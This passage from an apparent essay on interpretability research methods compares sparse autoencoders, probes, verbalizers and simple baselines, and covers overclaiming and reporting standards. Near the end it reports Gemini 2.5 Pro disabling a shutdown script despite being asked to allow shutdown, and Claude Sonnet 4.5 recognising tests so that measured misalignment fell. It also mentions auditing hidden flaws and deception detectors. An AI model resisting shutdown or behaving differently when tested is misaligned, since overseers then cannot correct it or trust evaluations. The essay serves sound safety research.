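| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a nearly threefold improvement, but the SAE scores had already risen before the researchers dropped any latents. That earlier rise accounts for 29 per cent of the total gain at layer 20 and 75 per cent (0.247 of 0.330) at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their different sample of instructions or the instability of the judge may explain it. If so, the other methods might also have scored higher in their setup, but the researchers copied those methods' scores from AxBench. Comparing the unfiltered and filtered SAEs from the same run isolates the effect of the new selection rule, a gain of 0.253 at layer 20 and 0.083 at layer 31.

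Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the filtered averages seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Suppose the latents for two of ten concepts score 1.0 and the other eight score 0.1. Removing those eight raises the average from 0.28 to 1.0, but doesn't help a user who wants one of them. Readers need to know how many concepts remained and how prompting and LoRA scored on the same ones.

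The output score takes little compute and is still useful as a warning that a latent won't steer the model. In a separate test, dropping latents with low scores roughly doubled how often the model used the promoted words, while dropping the same number at random made no difference. Some improvement was to be expected, because that test counts the same 20 tokens that the output score is based on, whereas AxBench's judge is more independent of the score.

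*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents whose activity correlates best with the desired behavior isn't the best way to select latents for steering. It finds that latents with directions close to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests using them to improve the selection, though a linear probe needs labelled examples.

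### Does giving SAEs labels change the claim?

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users tag posts with topics, for example "baseball". The researchers checked how well each latent's frequency in a post predicted each tag. They excluded tags with too few posts and latents with very low output scores, then steered Gemma-2-9B with the latents from the 50 best-matching latent-tag pairs.

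On several forums, the latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap came from answers that were less fluent or ignored the instruction. The results don't seem to depend heavily on tuning to particular data, since the researchers set up the method without using four of the forums or one of the two layers.

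Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that matching latents to human tags was enough to find ones that steer. But the method failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. The researchers also didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher with the simple tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, so LoRA might have too. The claim that SAEs are "on par with LoRA" is therefore based on comparing SAEs on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

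Using labels also changes what the experiment can show. AxBench mainly tested whether a user without labels could steer with an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether a dictionary contains latents that steer well once someone with labels has found them. They give good evidence that it does, though readers could easily have concluded otherwise from AxBench. But they selected the 50 concepts along with the latents, so their results don't show that a user could choose an arbitrary concept and steer towards it.

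A method that uses labels should also be compared with other methods that use the same labels. In AxBench, with the same 144 examples per concept, SAE latents scored 0.157 for steering, difference-in-means 0.239 and ReFT-r1 0.543. A fair test of the new selection procedure would train these methods and LoRA on the same Stack Exchange posts. The need for labels is also a weak reason to avoid supervised methods, because a language model can write a concept's examples for less than a cent.

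Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend their method for products. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is valuable for research, because it tests whether a latent's label is causally correct. For that purpose, a perfect judge matters more than beating a prompt, and AxBench's judge made mistakes. Turning up a latent labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, but the judge gave the drawing 0 for the concept. In a small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one kind of steering.

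### Search, deletion and filters

Like prompting, semantic search is a simple alternative to SAEs. It finds texts by meaning rather than exact wording. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and others try to find it. SAEs had looked like the best tool for this task until researchers tried semantic search. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the company's 2025 game, wrote on the forum LessWrong that semantic search had proved a good baseline. It doesn't require access to the model's activations, but an auditor needs the training data, and the data have to contain traces of the flaw. An outside auditor who has the model but not its data could still need another method.

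Marks mentions a similar surprise with SHIFT, a method for removing bias. The task resembles SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal. A classifier has to identify people's professions from short biographies after training on data in which profession and gender coincide. With SHIFT, a person looks through the latents that the classifier uses and switches off those that seem to concern gender. Another researcher instead deleted gendered words, such as "she" and "his", from the biographies, and this also did well.

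Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated biases. He still defends the reasoning behind SHIFT, because it can remove a known bias without labelled data that separates gender from profession, and he knows of almost no other technique that can. The deletion baseline also works without such data, but only because a short list of words carries most of the information about gender. A misleading clue based on writing style would be a better test of SHIFT, because there would be no words to delete.

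Unlearning methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, can be compared with even simpler methods. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues proposed prompts and filters as baselines. A prompt can tell the model not to discuss a subject, and a filter can block questions or answers that mention it. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about a virus correctly, and an unlearning method reduces this to 25. A filter that blocks 90 of the questions would leave about six correct answers. A test that only counts correct answers would therefore rank the filter first, even though it does not remove any knowledge from the model.

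That ranking may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because users can't switch off the filter. But if anyone can download the model, the comparison is unfair to unlearning, since whoever has the weights can run them without the filter or the prompt. In that case, the test should measure what only unlearning could achieve. Guo and colleagues came closer to this when they checked edited facts by rephrasing the questions and trying to teach the model the facts again. If a little retraining brings the dangerous knowledge back, the unlearning method has hidden it much as a filter would.

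### Does a description reveal more than the text?

Several newer methods use a second language model, the verbalizer, to describe the activations of a target model. A verbalizer can answer many questions correctly without revealing anything about the target model, because activations also contain information about the target's input text. If the text mentions Japan and the question is about the country's currency, the verbalizer only has to detect "Japan" in the activations and answer from its own knowledge.

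In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six sets of questions that earlier papers had used as evidence for verbalizers. Their baseline was the same language model, given only the text and the question. They compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into an untrained verbalizer, and LIT, which trains the verbalizer on activations from the whole text.

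| Target and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, even though Patchscopes gave one answer per layer and was marked correct if any of them was right. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. An ordinary language model given only these imperfect reconstructions averaged 0.64 on Llama, the same as LIT. These questions therefore can't test whether a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

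Li and colleagues invented people, assigned them home countries, foods, sports and other attributes, and trained target models on their biographies. A verbalizer that hadn't seen the biographies could answer questions about these people only by reading the target's knowledge from its activations. When the researchers also invented the attributes, so that lucky guesses were impossible, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six. After the researchers trained the verbalizer on the same invented world, LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35.

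In the reverse control, the verbalizer had learned the invented facts but the target hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should fail this test, because the target's activations don't contain the facts. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, about the same as when the target had learned the facts. The answers seem to have come from the verbalizers' own memory.

This control is stronger evidence than the zeros. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, with up to ten possible answers per question, so those activations may have contained little knowledge to read. The models were also fairly small. Li and colleagues still consider verbalizers promising, but want tests that control for where the knowledge comes from.

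Later methods have passed some tests of this kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and tests them on four auditing tasks. The best verbalizers matched or beat every other method that used the target's internals, and on three of the four tasks they matched or beat the best black-box method. The conference abstract reports that the verbalizers can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a target but that are absent from the input text.

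In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, other researchers report that the same oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invent details when asked for them. Many apparent successes were text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from the activation and paraphrases them. The online version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the example of a model that changes its mind in the middle of a calculation. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle can say that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty. A black-box method that reads the text could say the same. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) introduces AObench, a set of tests intended to be robust to text inversion.

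One good way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three models with different secret words read the same prompt, and the verbalizer gave three different answers, so it must have used something besides the prompt. To show that the verbalizer is needed for finding secret words, researchers would also have to compare it with someone who guesses the word from the models' hints.

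That paper uses a type of verbalizer introduced at Anthropic by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. Reconstruction quality is an intrinsic metric, like explained variance for an SAE, and has similar weaknesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a verbalizer that researchers initialised with implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible.

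The descriptions can also be specific to an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions of activations from 40 conversations with descriptions of other activations, and the true description led to a better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four false claims, the true description led to a better reconstruction only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. This is because a false detail barely changes the reconstruction. It increased the angle between the reconstructed and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with almost 24 degrees for a description of a different activation.

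*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that ordinary training makes activation explanations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds more unsupported details. A team that measures only prediction will miss the added details. Chen's alternative training method keeps the gain in usefulness and limits the growth in unsupported details.

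### An easy task or an unnecessary method?

In the LessWrong discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, Marks describes two conclusions researchers can draw when a simple baseline does well. The task may have been easier than it looked, in which case success on it was never strong evidence for SAEs. Or tasks that require looking inside a model may be rarer than people thought, which would make interpretability as a whole less important.

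Marks thinks the balance differs from case to case. He takes the success of semantic search almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is needed less often, because understanding training data by other means turned out to be easier than expected. But when linear probes also found misleading clues in datasets, he saw this mostly as shifting credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. He counts a probe as a non-interpretability baseline if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction.

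Another participant in the discussion agreed that black-box methods can answer many of today's questions about why a model did something, but thought this might not last. That is a reasonable argument for continuing interpretability research, but it doesn't show that any current method is useful. The participant also recommended trying strong baselines on every new project, and getting excited only when interpretability helps with a problem the baselines can't solve.

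Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from problems where suitable data are hard to obtain. For example, a model might say what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. If the two are the same in every available example, labelling those examples can't show which one the model is reporting. Somebody asked whether this would happen in practice, since researchers could put as much effort into creating better data as into interpretability. They disagree about how often that effort would succeed, and a single benchmark can't settle it.

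Researchers can still find out which conclusion fits their result by trying a harder version of the task, where the baseline should fail. For SHIFT, that means a bias that no list of words captures. If SHIFT works there and deleting words doesn't, the original task was too easy, but the method has a use. If SHIFT fails too, its success on the biographies probably depended on the same obvious words. If researchers can't find a harder version that anyone needs to solve, the method may work but be unnecessary.

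## Report the result so that readers can weigh it

A team can run the right comparisons and still mislead readers by claiming more than the results support. This seems to be common, although the existing counts are rough.

### How often the wording outruns the experiment

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of 186 claims about the insides of models, taken from 50 papers, with the experiments behind them. It places both on a three-step scale. The lowest step is association, for example that a probe can predict from an activation whether the model will refuse a request. The middle step is intervention, for example that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top step covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, such as that the model would have refused this request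 if the activation had been different, and claims that a component is necessary or is the only mechanism. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher step than its experiment.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main rating, with some human checks. It found a gap in 99 of the 185 claims it could score (53.5 per cent). Most were gaps of one step, where typically a team had swapped activations between two runs, seen the output change, and reported finding "the circuit" for a task. Another 23 claims had a gap of two steps, such as a probe result reported as something the model "encodes".

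Seven language models then rated the same claims from the same instructions, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, worked from a single fixed prompt this time and found a gap in only 41.9 per cent. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the experiments but 0.56 for the wording, below the standard of 0.6 they had set in advance. All seven models put the wording on the same step for only 34 per cent of claims.

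The result also depends on how the raters treated ordinary phrases. "The circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even if it meant only "the circuit we found", and hedges such as "may encode" didn't lower the step. Excusing the 12 gaps that rest entirely on such conventions lowers the share to 47 per cent. "Encodes" is on the top step in the raters' instructions but on the lowest in the same paper's checklist for authors, so someone who followed the checklist could still be counted as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. It is better evidence that readers often can't tell from a verb what kind of experiment a team ran.

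*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This roughly means that the findings didn't help anyone decide or do anything outside interpretability. A paper can have this fault without overstating anything. The figure also depends on how many reviewers read each paper. If three reviewers each flagged 8 per cent of papers at random, about 22 per cent of papers (1 − 0.92³) would get at least one flag.

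### Weak baselines in another field

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from research on partial differential equations, which describe, for example, how fluids flow. Researchers train neural networks to solve these equations faster than standard numerical methods can. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. In 76 of them, the network was supposedly faster.

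McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 articles against two rules. First, the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Second, the standard method must be efficient for that equation. Sixty of the 76 articles (79 per cent) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a network reported as 12 times faster was actually 35 to 500 times slower. In the most cited article, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to a sevenfold one. The ten were mostly well-known articles on simple equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

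The 79 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to interpretability. McGreivy and Hakim attribute many of the inefficient baselines to a lack of expertise, because machine-learning researchers often don't know the numerical methods well and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest. That explanation applies less to interpretability, where researchers all know logistic regression. The review also left out articles that made no comparison with a standard method, so its figure doesn't count missing baselines, which are one of the main faults in interpretability. The explanation most likely to carry over is that researchers make many choices after seeing results and tend to prefer those that make their method look good.

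*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a smaller case, a 2025 attempt to replicate seven papers which reported that reinforcement learning, a form of training, had improved language models' reasoning. The replicators did not find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores before training than other people had for the same models. Stoltz and colleagues point out that different prompt wording, or software that fails to recognise a correct answer, can unintentionally lower a baseline. None of these counts gives the share of interpretability papers with a weak or missing baseline.

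### What to record before and after the runs

A better report on Sieve, the invented SAE for spotting harmful requests, starts with a dated note that the team writes before the first run. (The figures are again made up.) The note states the task, the baselines and the smallest gain that would count as success. The task is to detect harmful requests to one chat model, the main baseline is logistic regression on the same activations, and Sieve succeeds if its AUC is at least 0.01 higher. If the baseline's AUC is 0.96, a gain of 0.01 would cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4 to 3 per cent. Without the note, the team could later pick a threshold that Sieve happens to pass. The team can still change the plan, as long as the paper explains what changed and when. McGreivy and Hakim also want a separate paragraph on how the researchers chose their baselines, including any doubt about which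 one is the best available.

A success threshold is harder to set for a claim about how a model works. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a vague idea into a testable one. They start with the claim that neurons responding to particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which no result could contradict. A first revision says that if such neurons matter, we should find some. This can be tested, but finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better version predicts that accuracy will fall when researchers switch those neurons off. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs, and also tests a rival explanation. For example, switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the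 network instead relies more on directions that combine many neurons, removing such a direction should reduce accuracy more than switching off single neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos had a practical reason to distrust claims that are only about something's existence. In earlier research, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. Such neurons turned out to be largely unnecessary, and some networks performed better with less selectivity. For Sieve's poison latent, a testable prediction would be that switching it off changes the model's answers about poisons more than switching off a random latent that is similarly active, and leaves other answers unchanged.

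The team can keep its figure of twelve clear latents but should print twelve random ones beside it, drawn before anyone looked at them, and state both selection rules in the caption. Leavitt and Morcos also recommend showing where an example lies in the overall distribution. If raters have scored 100 random latents for clarity, the team can add to the caption that the poison latent scored higher than 97 of them.

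For each method, the paper should list how many settings the team tried, how much data and computing time it used, and roughly how long people worked on it. These totals should include abandoned versions. If the team spent three months improving Sieve and an afternoon on the probe, readers need to know that, even if both methods got ten settings in the final comparison.

Readers also need the results of repeated runs. Suppose the team trains Sieve and the probe five times, each time with a new random seed and a new selection of training data. Sieve's AUC minus the probe's comes to −0.05, −0.03, −0.06, −0.04 and −0.07. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so the 95 per cent margin is

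2.78 × 0.016 / √5 ≈ 0.02

and the interval runs from −0.07 to −0.03. It covers variation between training runs only. A small test set adds uncertainty, which the team can estimate by repeatedly drawing new test sets at random from the one it has. It should draw whole groups of related examples. Joshi and colleagues drew whole papers instead of single claims, because claims from the same paper tend to be alike. If a team has 1,000 test prompts written from 20 templates, it should draw templates.

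The last step is to match the wording to the evidence. The first two rows of this table follow an example from Joshi and colleagues.

| What the team did | Wording this supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a probe to predict refusals | "Refusal can be predicted from this layer" | "The model decides here whether to refuse" |
| Changed an activation and saw more refusals | "On these prompts, this change makes refusals more frequent" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
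| Tested one latent on new texts | "One latent tracks requests for poisons" | "Sieve's latents track human concepts" |
| Beat the best single neuron | "The best latent beats the best neuron" | "Sieve is a strong detector" |

Joshi and colleagues hold up two papers as good examples of careful wording. The verbs in those papers mostly describe what a method achieved, not what happens inside the model.

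### One abstract, written twice

Sieve's team might first write this:

> We introduce Sieve, a sparse autoencoder that reveals how language models represent harm. Sieve reconstructs activations more faithfully than previous methods, and its latents correspond to human concepts such as requests for poisons. We find a latent that encodes harmful intent and detects it far more accurately than individual neurons. Sieve is a powerful new tool for AI safety.

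Each comparison here is based on a correct number, but the team studied only one language model, while the abstract refers to language models in general. The sentence about human concepts is based on twelve latents that the team chose. "Encodes" suggests that the model uses the latent, which the team did not test. A single neuron is also a weak baseline for comparison.

After the missing experiments, the abstract could read:

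> We test whether Sieve, a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents, helps detect harmful requests to one open chat model. Before training, we chose our main baseline, logistic regression on the same activations, and defined success as beating its AUC by at least 0.01. Sieve did not meet this criterion. Over five runs, its best latent had an average AUC of 0.91, against 0.96 for logistic regression (difference −0.05, 95% interval −0.07 to −0.03). We tried ten settings for each method. Raters found a single concept in 60 of 100 random latents. One latent was active on 46 of 50 new requests for poisons and on 3 of 50 passages about poison from detective novels. We did not test other models or languages, or whether the model uses these latents.

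The second version is about twice as long and much less exciting. Someone who needs a detector can see from it that logistic regression is the better choice, and someone who wants to explore a model without labels can see that most of the latents make sense. Lack of space is a weak excuse for the first version, because in the ratings by Joshi and colleagues, claims elsewhere in the papers had a gap almost as often (52.9 per cent) as claims in abstracts (53.3 per cent).

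### Run the cheap checks first

Some of these experiments take minutes and others take weeks. If any one of several checks could end a project, the order that saves the most time on average starts with the lowest value of

hours the check takes / chance that it overturns the result

Suppose a baseline takes 0.1 hours and has a 30 per cent chance of overturning the result, while training SAEs with random parts takes 36 hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If the two outcomes are independent, running the baseline first takes 0.1 + 0.7 × 36 ≈ 25 hours on average. The other order takes slightly more than 36 hours. Nobody knows these chances exactly, but the times differ so much that rough guesses are enough to choose the order.

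For an SAE like Sieve, the order would be something like this, with approximate costs.

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| State how many latents, texts and settings the team looked at | Minutes |
| Train a linear probe and find principal components on stored activations | Minutes |
| Count words, or ask a language model | Minutes to an hour |
| Rate 30 to 100 random latents | Hours |
| Repeat the evaluation with new seeds | Hours |
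| Train SAEs with random parts | A day or two of computing |
| Build an out-of-distribution test set | Days |
| Try the method in real use | Weeks or more |

The claim determines which of these checks are necessary. A team that claims only to have found a latent for poisons can skip the comparison with a probe.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives similar advice about choosing methods. The company's interpretability team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that use activations take a lot of compute on a model of that size, so the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took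 priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they investigated no further.

### How early to ask for a practical test

Researchers disagree about when a new method should have to be shown to work on a practical task. The Google DeepMind team wants this to happen early. It uses the term "proxy task" for an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting whether future models behave differently when tested.

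Its main evidence is the team's own research on SAEs. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing what a lower error meant for people using the SAEs. The team believes it learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests, and would have progressed much faster by starting with them.

The team also describes a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers partly repaired a safety test that no longer worked, even though they understood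 little of what was happening inside the model.

A few days later, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the resulting picture can mislead, whereas a real debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argued that people who don't know why a safety method works can't predict when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones.

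Gao still wants to measure progress, and he thinks ambitious research has good tests of its own. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside a supposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs as well. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As a sign of progress, he notes that a circuit from 2022 had more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen components of 64 channels each), while his team has explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is harder to make because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret.

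Commenters have objected to each position. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Under Gao's post, a commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, it is unclear why that isn't pragmatic interpretability too.

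The two camps are closer on testing than their titles suggest. The Google DeepMind team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the insight. A correct prediction about the model's behavior can be enough. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 result, also finds objective tasks useful at the end, but not very helpful along the way. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced testable ideas. The DeepMind team thinks this works partly because his group has early access to new models, where there is usually something interesting to find.

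Researchers still disagree about whether reverse engineering should have to help with practical tasks or can be judged by tests of understanding alone. Their arguments rely heavily on individual cases, such as SAEs and Darwin, which are also selected examples. Nobody has compared groups of researchers who worked under each standard.

The evidence a single paper needs depends more on the contribution it claims than on its stage of development. The DeepMind team considers baselines crucial when the contribution is a method, while a paper about how a model works mainly has to make predictions that could fail. On that view, a first paper on a new dictionary could reasonably omit the practical test if it only reports what the dictionary contains. It would still need random examples and a random control, which take little effort compared with what other people would waste by building on an artefact.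 If the authors recommend the dictionary in the abstract for detecting harmful requests, they should include the fair comparison that Sharkey and colleagues ask for. Orgad and colleagues want usefulness to become a core criterion for the field, but they also defend exploratory research. They cite a 2021 paper that described one part of language models as a kind of memory. It proposed no specific application but led others to develop methods for editing facts in models.

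A practical test has limits too. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it will also be present in the real situation. The DeepMind team makes a similar point with a hypothetical lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real deception that lacks them.

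### Incentives and unpublished failures

Many researchers blame overstatement on what journals, conferences and employers reward. The best evidence for missing negative results again comes from McGreivy and Hakim. In a random sample of abstracts in their field, 232 mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles that claimed a speed advantage with 60 randomly chosen articles on a type of network known to be much slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80 per cent reported relative speed in the abstract. In the second, 8 per cent did so in the abstract and only 12 per cent anywhere in the article. This comparison is skewed because an article had to report relative speed to be included in the first group. Some authors in the second group may also have left speed out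 because researchers in the field already knew these networks were slower. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

Explanations of why this happens are more speculative. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that careers depend on the assumption that machine learning will be useful for science. Orgad and colleagues think reviewers reward new methods and dismiss applications as mere engineering. Gao thinks few people want to write a paper that applies a stricter test, because the result may look no more impressive than earlier ones. These explanations are plausible, but none of these researchers measured how much the incentives change what people publish. Some teams did publish negative results on SAEs, including teams that had hoped for positive ones, but nobody knows how many other negative results went unpublished.

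McGreivy and Hakim propose that reviewers reject a paper if its comparison with baselines was unfair, but not because its method lost to a baseline. Reviewers could adopt this rule immediately. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the planned analysis before the experiments. If the reviewers accept the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal or conference publishes the paper whatever the result. This would suit a test like Sieve's, where the team can name the task and the baselines in advance. It would be harder to use for a project like Lindsey's, which for its first month or two had no hypothesis to register.
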